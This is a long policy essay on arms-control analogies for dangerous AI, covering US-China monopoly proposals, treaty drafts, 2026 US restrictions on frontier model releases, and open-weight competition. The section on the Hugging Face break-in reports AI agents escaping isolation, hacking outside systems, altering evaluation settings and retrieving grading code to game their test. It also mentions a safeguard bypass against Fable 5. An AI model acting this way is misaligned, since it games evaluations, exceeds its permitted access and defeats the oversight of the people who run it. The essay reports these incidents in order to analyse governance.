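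The United States gave up little by making the pledge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* rates the value of such tests as low, and the American military, which depends heavily on satellites, supported the pledge early. An official from an allied country told Sooi that the pledge's narrow wording also reflected an American wish to keep some flexibility in space.

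The Chinese expert suspected that Washington could find a way around the pledge. In 2008 the United States shot down one of its own failing satellites and said it did so to protect people from the toxic fuel on board. Nicholas Johnson, NASA's chief debris scientist at the time, has since written that this was the real reason. But the pledge covers only tests, and any state could say it was destroying a satellite for safety.

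### The position in 2026

The pledge has gained few new supporters since late 2023. By January 2025, 37 countries had joined the United States in making it, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. There is still no treaty. A UN working group on preventing an arms race in space began a four-year process in April 2025.

The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* covers 13 countries that are developing ways to attack or disrupt satellites, and mentions reports that China may have a new direct-ascent interceptor. Anti-satellite tests by the United States, Russia, China and India have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

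In war, however, states have used only methods that destroy nothing in orbit, such as jamming. The American pledge does not cover these methods, and a cut-off date would be hard to apply to them. Anyone with good radar can see that a satellite has broken up, but a government can test a jammer without other countries knowing whether it worked.

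## Proposals for the United States and China to control weapons-capable AI

A powerful AI model is even easier to hide than a satellite jammer, because it is a computer file. Some researchers nevertheless want the United States and China to keep the most dangerous AI to themselves, much as the nuclear powers tried to keep the bomb. They worry most about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field. Anyone who controlled one or stole a copy could have it design weapons.

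Felix Choussat makes the fullest case for such a monopoly. He studies competition between the United States and China at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, according to AI Frontiers' profile *Felix Choussat*. He presented his essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* as a test of ideas he was still unsure about, but he has firmly defended its main argument elsewhere.

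### From cheap expertise to a monopoly

Choussat starts with what makes weapons expensive. A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which expert advice does not make easier to get. For some other weapons, the scarce ingredient is expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was rich, but its attempted biological attacks in the 1990s failed because its members did not understand the organisms they were growing. An AI that could replace the missing expert would remove that obstacle. A company might build one by accident, since much of the knowledge that helps a system find medicines would also help someone spread disease. Choussat expects superintelligence to invent new weapons that are cheap, enormously destructive and almost impossible to defend against.

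Such an AI would be expensive to train at first, but the cost would fall quickly. Choussat estimates that each year a dollar spent on training buys about three times as much effective computing power as it did the year before, as chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods. A 2024 study by the research group Epoch AI found that better methods alone had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At Choussat's rate, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $37 million in three years, $4 million in five, and $1 million in just over six. If costs only halved each year, they would take ten years to fall to $1 million.

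The same improvements also let the developers with the most computers train even better models. The richest developers will therefore usually find a dangerous capability first, and for a while few others will be able to afford it. Choussat calls this interval a nonproliferation window and wants governments to act before it closes. If the first developer spends $1 billion, a terrorist group can raise $10 million, and the cost falls threefold each year, governments have a little over four years.

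In practice they may have much less time. When Choussat was writing, models that anyone could download were about three months behind the best private ones. Wealthy companies had trained these downloadable models and given them away, so nobody had to wait for training to become cheap.

He concludes that the first states to reach superintelligence should stop everyone else from building it. He expects those states to be the United States and China, after each has nationalised its leading AI companies. The two states might take over the whole supply chain for AI hardware and permit only systems that follow their joint rules. Other people would still benefit from AI. For example, they could use a superhuman medical researcher, as long as its makers had monitored it and trained it to refuse to help with a biological weapon.

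This is a licensed-few model with two authorised possessors, and both would have strong reasons to police it. Neither wants terrorists to have such weapons, and the spread of superintelligence would end their shared dominance. Each would also lose more to a newcomer than it would in a larger group. In the earlier invented example, where possessors divide an advantage of 120 units equally, a third possessor would take 20 units from each of the first two, while a fourth would take 10 from each of three.

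But enforcement would get harder every year, because falling costs would let smaller and smaller groups train a dangerous system. Choussat thinks the possessors would have to keep expanding their surveillance and policing, or use their early lead for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that leaves others unable to build superintelligence. The United States took no such step in the four years when it alone had the bomb.

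### Defences, bargaining and control of materials

Choussat considers several alternatives to a monopoly and thinks each would fail without one. The most popular is to build better defences. Before a society could safely release superintelligence, it would need to install protection everywhere against every cheap weapon the system could design. Monitoring sewage and screening orders for synthetic DNA might stop an ordinary pandemic but do little against mirror bacteria. Mistakes would be permanent, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. He still thinks defences are worth building, since each one lets governments safely release somewhat more capable systems.

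Governments could also bargain with the owners of dangerous weapons or threaten to retaliate. But threats may not deter terrorists or a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. Even rational owners can misjudge one another or have goals that no deal can reconcile. Choussat expects that if enough actors own such a weapon, one of them will eventually use it.

Controlling materials works fairly well for nuclear weapons because they require rare materials. But a weapon's cost doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it can do, and future weapons may require only materials that ordinary laboratories buy. Choussat argues that if preventing mirror bacteria meant monitoring every laboratory and every order, a government might as well use that power to restrict AI.

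This comparison is the weakest part of his case. Restricting AI would also require a great deal of monitoring and, unlike laboratory inspections, would give two governments control of superintelligence. He is also more convincing about each measure alone than about all of them together. If, to use invented numbers, controls on materials stopped 90 per cent of attempted attacks and defences stopped 90 per cent of the rest, one attempt in a hundred would succeed. Most countries could tolerate that if an attack killed hundreds of people, but no country could if it might kill everyone. His conclusion therefore depends on superintelligence being able to make at least one cheap weapon that deadly. He acknowledges this, and nobody yet knows whether superintelligence could make one.

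### Three other designs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. If one state seemed close to gaining one, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and with strikes on data centres if those failed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and give rivals some view of what happens inside them.

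Under these proposals, governments would keep weapons-capable AI from terrorists, which is in every state's interest. They would track advanced AI chips and protect models from theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates a prediction from a recommendation that readers had confused. The prediction is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because China would threaten or sabotage the attempt. The recommendation is that the two countries should advance slowly together under that threat. The prediction could be wrong, since China might not notice an American project in time or might not dare to attack the data centres of a nuclear power. The recommendation could still be sound, but people who favour a slow joint advance would then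 have to strengthen the deterrent before relying on it.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager 2024) describes a regime much closer to the nuclear treaty, called NPT+. A few great powers would go on developing the most advanced AI models. They would agree on norms for using the models, keep them from everyone else, and compensate the excluded states. People in those states could still use the models over the internet, but only on computers that the great powers control. The great powers would enforce the rules with rewards, sanctions and export controls.

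NPT+ would need less inspection than a ban, because watching goods cross a border is less intrusive than watching what a great power does at home. Cheating would also matter less, since a tenth possessor changes the balance of power less than the first. But export controls may weaken over time, because great powers like to arm their allies and companies like to sell abroad. After the Cold War, for example, Western governments replaced their strict controls on exports to communist states with a looser arrangement. Partly excluding a state can even increase the danger, because it may skimp on safety to keep up with rivals that have more computers.

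Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to choose among NPT+, a system of inspected limits, and an international monopoly like the one in the Baruch Plan. They doubt that major powers will accept inspected limits on an important military technology they cannot replace, the same doubt Trager raised about autonomous weapons.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants the United States and China to control weapons-capable AI by treaty. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban everyone from building superintelligence. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Developers would have to report training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations to a new international agency beforehand, and the agency could refuse them. Developers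 could carry out smaller runs freely. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a declared building under inspection.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so an uninspected cluster would need two years to reach 10²⁴. But better methods would weaken a fixed limit over time. If they made training three times as efficient each year, then five years from now a run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what takes 243 times as many today. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training and lets the agency change the limits.

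The agency's council would have fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none would have a veto. A majority could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Treaty members could trade AI chips under supervision, while non-members would normally get none. If any state, inside or outside the treaty, seemed to be building superintelligence, a treaty member could sabotage, seize or bomb its hardware as a last resort.

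*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), another MIRI proposal, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce a similar halt. People could keep using current, safe AI during the halt, which would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk. The two countries would supply most of the power to enforce the halt but would also be bound by it.

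| Proposal | Who may develop the most dangerous AI | What others receive | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choussat's monopoly | The United States and China | Restricted systems | The two governments |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | No fixed list, but rivals sabotage any bid for a monopoly | AI with safeguards against misuse | Great powers against each other, and all governments against terrorists |
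| NPT+ | A few great powers | Compensation, and use over the internet | The great powers |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Nobody | Supervised chips and less capable AI, for members | An international agency, backed by members' force |

### Power over everyone else

Choussat admits that his plan would leave most of humanity at the mercy of two governments. He thinks the result might be tolerable even if a handful of officials or executives ended up in charge. He expects superintelligence to make goods so cheap that a few generous people in that group could give everyone an excellent life while giving up little. They could threaten to retaliate with the same terrible weapons if greedier colleagues tried to stop them, much as North Korea's nuclear bombs protect its government from the United States.

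The reader who objected to the essay did not believe this, arguing that many people enjoy power over others, often more than generosity, and that comfort without power lasts only as long as the powerful allow. North Korea's bombs protect its rulers but do not protect its citizens from those rulers. The reader also did not expect ordinary people's economic value to save them, since masters have always profited from slaves.

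Choussat and his critic agree that threats can protect people. Choussat would have ordinary people rely on a threat that someone else makes on their behalf, while the critic wants them to be able to make threats themselves.

If small groups could get weapons that threaten everyone, the number of holders matters more than their character. Suppose a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of using a catastrophic weapon in any year. The chance that at least one of them will is 63 per cent. If only two governments have the weapon, and each has a 1 per cent chance of using it, the chance that at least one will is about 2 per cent, even though each government is ten thousand times as likely to use it as each of those people. This is a strong argument for having few holders, but the risk would still be high, since a 2 per cent chance each year becomes about 87 per cent over a century.

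Choussat's better reply is to widen political control over a few systems instead of letting more people have their own. Congress could vote on the aims of an American superintelligence, or the system could consult digital stand-ins for individual voters. He draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, which a small group in Washington can't easily turn on the rest of the country because too many people in the chain of command would have to cooperate. He thinks a coup is most likely while a project is still developing its system, so he wants legislators to know more about the project and have more control over it from the start.

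These measures would help Americans but not Brazilians or Nigerians, who cannot vote for members of Congress. China has no competitive national elections through which even its own citizens could exercise such control. The nuclear comparison is also weaker because a long chain of command protects people when soldiers and officials can refuse an order, and a superintelligence that obeyed its owners might make those soldiers and officials unnecessary. People outside the two countries would need some control over the system themselves, and none of Choussat's examples would give them any.

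### If nobody can control the authorised system

A misaligned superintelligence might act against its owner's wishes, whereas a warhead does nothing unless someone launches it or makes a mistake. If it did, a government that had built one would gain nothing from being one of the few to have it, and would be in the same danger as everyone else, like a laboratory that had made mirror bacteria. The argument for letting a few actors hold such a weapon therefore depends on their being able to control what they build.

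Choussat gives uncontrolled superintelligence as one reason to limit the number of developers. Having fewer developers would help for the same reason that having fewer smallpox laboratories did. But his plan also depends on the two authorised systems doing what their governments intend. MIRI is unwilling to rely on that, and compares the danger from a single superintelligence to a mass nuclear exchange.

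Rivalry between the two possessors would make an accident more likely. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* warns that a race increases the risk of losing control. It also argues that if superintelligence offers a decisive military advantage, China would reasonably see an American project as a threat to its existence. Licensing both countries would not end the race, so they would need a separate agreement on how fast each could develop AI, and a way to verify compliance.

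Emery-Xu and colleagues think much depends on whether developers will always have a reason to take more risks. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit their warheads because, once each could retaliate after any attack, an extra warhead was worth little. Something similar could happen with AI if researchers learned to make one kind of system safe and other kinds were only slightly more capable. Restricting development to a few states might then be enough. But if every advance offers a large advantage at some risk, even a small group of developers will eventually have a disaster. There is little sign yet that the incentive to take risks is fading, since AI companies are still competing hard to build more capable systems.

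### Why a model is harder to guard than uranium

Anyone with one copy of an AI model can make a thousand more, whereas a state that wants ten times as many bombs needs about ten times as much enriched uranium. In 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online for everybody. Owners also cannot take back stolen copies. Hackers stole a US National Security Agency tool for breaking into Microsoft Windows, and others then used it in a 2017 attack that did more than $10 billion of damage.

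Choussat thinks cryptography is usually a better comparison than nuclear weapons. For about thirty years after the Second World War, the American government had a near-monopoly on advanced codes because few others could afford the computers. University researchers rediscovered its methods in the 1970s, and the monopoly collapsed by the 1990s, when home computers could run them. Choussat considers this a good outcome only because codes mostly protect people. The history counts against his proposal, since falling costs ended a monopoly that a powerful government had tried hard to keep.

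The best reply is that the hardware is harder to copy. Emery-Xu and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that training a model takes algorithms, data and computing power, and that the first two are easy to steal or share. But the most advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. At the time, the computing power for a frontier model cost around $100 million, so there were few buyers to watch. Most were companies, which governments can fine or regulate more easily than they can restrain a foreign state.

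Chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, but controlling them works best before a model exists. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so a thief who could never have trained the model may still be able to use it. Inspecting AI weapons could also weaken them in a way that counting warheads does not, because if inspectors reveal how an AI-designed cyberattack works, the intended victim can fix the flaw it exploits.

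AI's usefulness would also make exclusion harder to accept. Most countries manage without enriching uranium, and those with nuclear power stations can buy the fuel. Few would willingly give up advanced AI if medicine, industry and defence came to depend on it, so they would lose much more by being excluded than they do under the NPT. Using a model over the internet would give them many of the benefits, but the country that held the model could raise the price, read what users sent or cut them off in a dispute. Controls on chips would fail completely or almost completely if ordinary businesses needed the same chips as dangerous AI.

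### Would Washington and Beijing cooperate?

Choussat thinks the United States and China might work together to control weapons-capable AI. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons, as Coe and Vaynman documented, although they were further apart in ideology and traded much less than the United States and China do today. Relations between Washington and Beijing have also survived severe strain. After the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, President Bush secretly kept up contact with Chinese leaders despite anger in Congress and among the public. Choussat is less sure that either government will understand the danger in time.

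American policy has so far mostly tried to exclude China. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to the country since 2022. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, recommended forms of international governance that "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues conceded that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist.

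The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In January the US Commerce Department relaxed its rules so that Nvidia could apply to sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to Chinese customers. This eased trade but did not establish joint control. Washington also began restricting some American companies' releases of advanced models, so it now treats such models at least partly as a security matter, as Choussat expected. At the NPT conference that spring, the two governments quarrelled over disarmament, but both helped delete commitments that would have bound them. They may therefore find it easier to agree to keep weapons-capable AI from others than to limit their own.

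Excluding China from the foreign chip market also weakens the best tool a joint monopoly would have, which is control of a single chip supply chain. If China can't rely on buying foreign chips, it has a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Once there are two, each government has to trust the other to police the one it controls.

The United States and China would both be tempted to make exceptions for friends, as they did with nuclear weapons. Without exceptions, the United States would have to deny superintelligence to Britain, France and Japan, and China would have to deny it to Russia and Pakistan.

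The United States and China also could not simply coerce everyone who refused. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states would be excluded, and Russia or France could threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who bombed its data centres. The NPT's nuclear-armed members did not face this problem when they pressed most other states not to acquire nuclear weapons. Choussat recognises that the enforcers would need enough power to overcome such threats. The two governments might therefore have to build superintelligence, and trust it with their defence, before they could stop others from building it.

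## Approved developers and restricted AI models in 2026

While researchers were designing a joint monopoly for the United States and China, the American government began to influence who could use the most capable AI models built at home. This was a partial, domestic version of the licensed-few model, with companies as the few. Their commercial AI models are also very good at finding ways to break into computers, though nobody licensed the companies to stockpile weapons. American companies may still train whatever they like, and the presidential order behind the new policy disclaims any licensing. The government has mainly influenced when a company releases an AI model and to whom.

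An approved customer also has much less control over a model than a nuclear state has over its weapons. The customer sends requests to the model, which runs on the developer's computers, and never gets a copy, so the developer can cut off access at any time.

### From a voluntary order to export controls

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software, but did not release it to the public.

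President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days, but Trump worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described the final version as a sign that the administration still had little desire to regulate the industry.

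Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department went much further and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two versions of a new Anthropic model. The company had released both on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners. Before the ban, researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply at once only by withdrawing both models for everyone.

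Anthropic thought the finding was too minor to justify this. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could do the same. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also rejects more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings when someone gets around the safeguards, and computing power for testing. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

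OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The government cleared a general release on 8 July.

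### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare. He had given his reasons in August in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. No single step amounts to a licence, but a company that receives a "voluntary" request knows what happened to Anthropic, and Conner thinks OpenAI certainly took note.

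Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave some evidence for this view when he said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Conner's conclusion has support on the right as well as among the administration's opponents on the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had already called the scheme involuntary licensing in June.

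The word describes what officials did that summer better than it describes the order. The legal basis for those actions is uncertain. Export law traditionally covers the transfer of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes its extension to the mere use of a model as unprecedented. An article in Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a permit system without a basis in statute. The arrangement therefore depends a good deal on companies preferring to cooperate rather than fight it.

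The system also lacks the published list of requirements that licensing systems normally have. The administration finished its framework in August and described it to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, but did not plan to publish it, according to Techdirt. In early November it was still refusing to release information, The Information reported. The NPT's cut-off date was arbitrary, but it was public and no official could move it to help a friend. Conner worries about hypothetical cases in which a president secretly gives one party a powerful new model before an election and denies it to the other, or holds up one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model for a time, but wants Congress to require disclosure and allow appeals to the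 courts. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but only under a transparent process set out in law.

### Who got the models, and on what terms

| Model and date | First users | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations | Defensive security work, with lessons shared |
| Claude Mythos 5, 26 June (after the ban) | More than 100 American institutions on a government list | No export licence needed for them or their foreign staff |
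| GPT-5.6, 26 June | About 20 partners | OpenAI tells the government who they are |

The named partners for Mythos Preview included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase and several security companies. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay. In early June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, all of which had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. OpenAI runs a similar programme for those of its models that have fewer restrictions on hacking. Applicants prove who they are and describe their planned defensive work, and they may use the models only for lawful, authorised work (OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*).

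Companies therefore made the first choices, and the government joined in later. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two developers now help decide which defenders have the best tools. A security company without access has to compete against others that have it. Foreign governments have even less say. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that European officials and other American allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. American officials had worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

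Excluded organisations still benefit from the arrangement. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and when a partner repairs a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer.

The access lists also grew quickly, which is a problem for the licensed-few model. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200 in six months, then opened three levels of access to any security professional who qualifies. A nuclear power loses its advantage when it shares the bomb, but an AI developer makes money each time it lets someone use its model, as long as nobody gets a copy. The developer's advantage comes from being one of the few companies that can build such a model, so if the incentive argument is right, it should welcome new customers and try to hold back new builders.

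### Do the leading developers try to hold others back?

Approved developers do try to stop others from building powerful AI, especially Chinese companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for strict controls on chip exports in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong, low-cost model. He said the aim was to stop an authoritarian state from gaining military dominance, and that China should still benefit from AI in science and medicine. The controls also hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

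Nvidia, which sells the chips, has campaigned against the controls. It also develops AI models and was one of the first partners for Mythos Preview, but it has more to gain from selling chips than from keeping other developers out. Gheorghe found the same conflict among the companies and governments that sold nuclear technology.

Developers also try to stop others from distilling their models, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It warned that models copied this way might lack safeguards. This danger is real, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms also forbid customers from using their models' answers to build a competing model with excellent safeguards,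 a restriction that protects the developers' business.

Amazon's behaviour in June is harder to classify. It was an approved partner, and its chief executive took the concerns about Anthropic's models to the Treasury secretary, according to The Next Web (2026). One member of the privileged group therefore policed another, which broadly fits the nuclear model. Amazon builds its own AI models and would benefit from a rival's setbacks. But it had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so a ban was bad for its business. Concern about security explains its behaviour at least as well as rivalry does.

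Amodei's November 2026 plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would bind Anthropic itself. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but a company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

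David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that the companies want regulation that suits them. The charge is plausible because compliance has fixed costs. If evaluators and risk assessments cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% for a company with $500 million.

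Amodei's defenders can answer that the rules are for frontier laboratories, and a company too small to pay for evaluators is unlikely to be training a frontier model. The waiting period would also set the leader back most, because it has the strongest model to use in building the next one. If the leader waited 90 days, a competitor three months behind that did not have to wait could catch up. The leader will therefore want the rule to apply to everyone, whether it cares about safety or profit, so its support for the plan is little evidence of its motives. The details of the law matter more. A threshold set too low would cover smaller companies, and officials with the power to block training could use it against any company they disliked.

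An open letter from people with less to gain from regulation is some evidence of sincere concern. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many such employees own shares in their companies, and a slowdown could make those shares less valuable.

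Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal problem that the superpowers never had. According to the Associated Press, paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported a slowdown. If the companies did agree to hold back better products, their customers have a fair complaint, whatever the motive. But American antitrust law generally protects competitors that jointly ask the government for a new law, so the case may depend on whether the plaintiffs can show that the companies also made a private agreement.

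Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. American companies that made a private deal about AI, as the superpowers did about the bomb, could end up in court, so they need the government to enforce any limits.

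### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, the same month the government cleared GPT-5.6 for general release, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents for hacking ability. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them had been communicating with one another, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

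On 19 July, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to the company's account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

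The access lists could not have prevented this, because they are meant to keep dangerous models from untrustworthy customers, and this model was still with its developer. Nobody had stolen or jailbroken it. The executive order covers the period shortly before a release, when a company may already have been testing a model for weeks. Smallpox also escaped from approved laboratories, although the virus, unlike the model, was not acting toward a goal.

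Like OpenAI, Anthropic has disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December. A short list of approved developers limits the number of places where this can happen, but being on the list does not slow a developer that is racing its competitors.

Outsiders also learn of such failures late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal in June, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age. After these incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said that voluntary reporting had proved insufficient and called for mandatory reporting, with powers to investigate. The companies have made some concessions. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff much the same access as its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI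 reached agreements with METR and three other assessors in November. This is more than the NPT requires of its five nuclear-weapon states, but either company could end its arrangement if it became inconvenient.

### How far behind are the open models?

Restrictions on a model are useful only until someone else offers the same abilities without restrictions. The main threat to them is open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these models lagged the most advanced ones by about three months on average, and in December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind.

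Test scores are a rougher measure of the gap. Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December, passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, against 85 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI. That difference is large, but nobody can convert it directly into a lag in months, and a model may be further behind in hacking than in ordinary programming. Amazon's decision also shows that a company behind the leaders may gain by giving its model away, even if the company is on the leaders' access lists.

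Competitors can end a developer's exclusivity sooner than open models do. Eighty days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was competitive with it on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much text.

Anyone could have downloaded a model similar to Mythos Preview by early July 2026 if open models needed three months to match it, or by January 2027 if they needed nine. A 30-day government review uses up a third of a three-month lead but only a ninth of a nine-month one. The exclusive period is most valuable if defenders spend it repairing software, since a repair still protects people after the lead has gone. After a flaw is found, somebody then has to write the repair and persuade users to install it. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, more than a hundred technology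 executives asked the government to lift the June ban, complaining that it had "taken the best models away from defenders".

The ban may have withheld very little from attackers. One of the models that reproduced Amazon's demonstration was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Anthropic reported this and had an obvious interest in doing so, but if it is correct, a hacker cut off from Fable in June could have got the same help from a Chinese company that the Commerce Department does not control. Attackers could not have replaced Mythos 5 in this way if, as Anthropic says, its full hacking ability was well beyond that of any other model.

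The US government has few good ways to deal with open models. Its framework reportedly excludes them. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the danger, but only at certain points. Chips are the obvious thing to control, though falling training costs will weaken chip controls too.

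RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restricting American models may help their Chinese rivals. A foreign company that Washington leaves off its list of approved companies can turn to a Chinese model, and its payments would help fund the next one.
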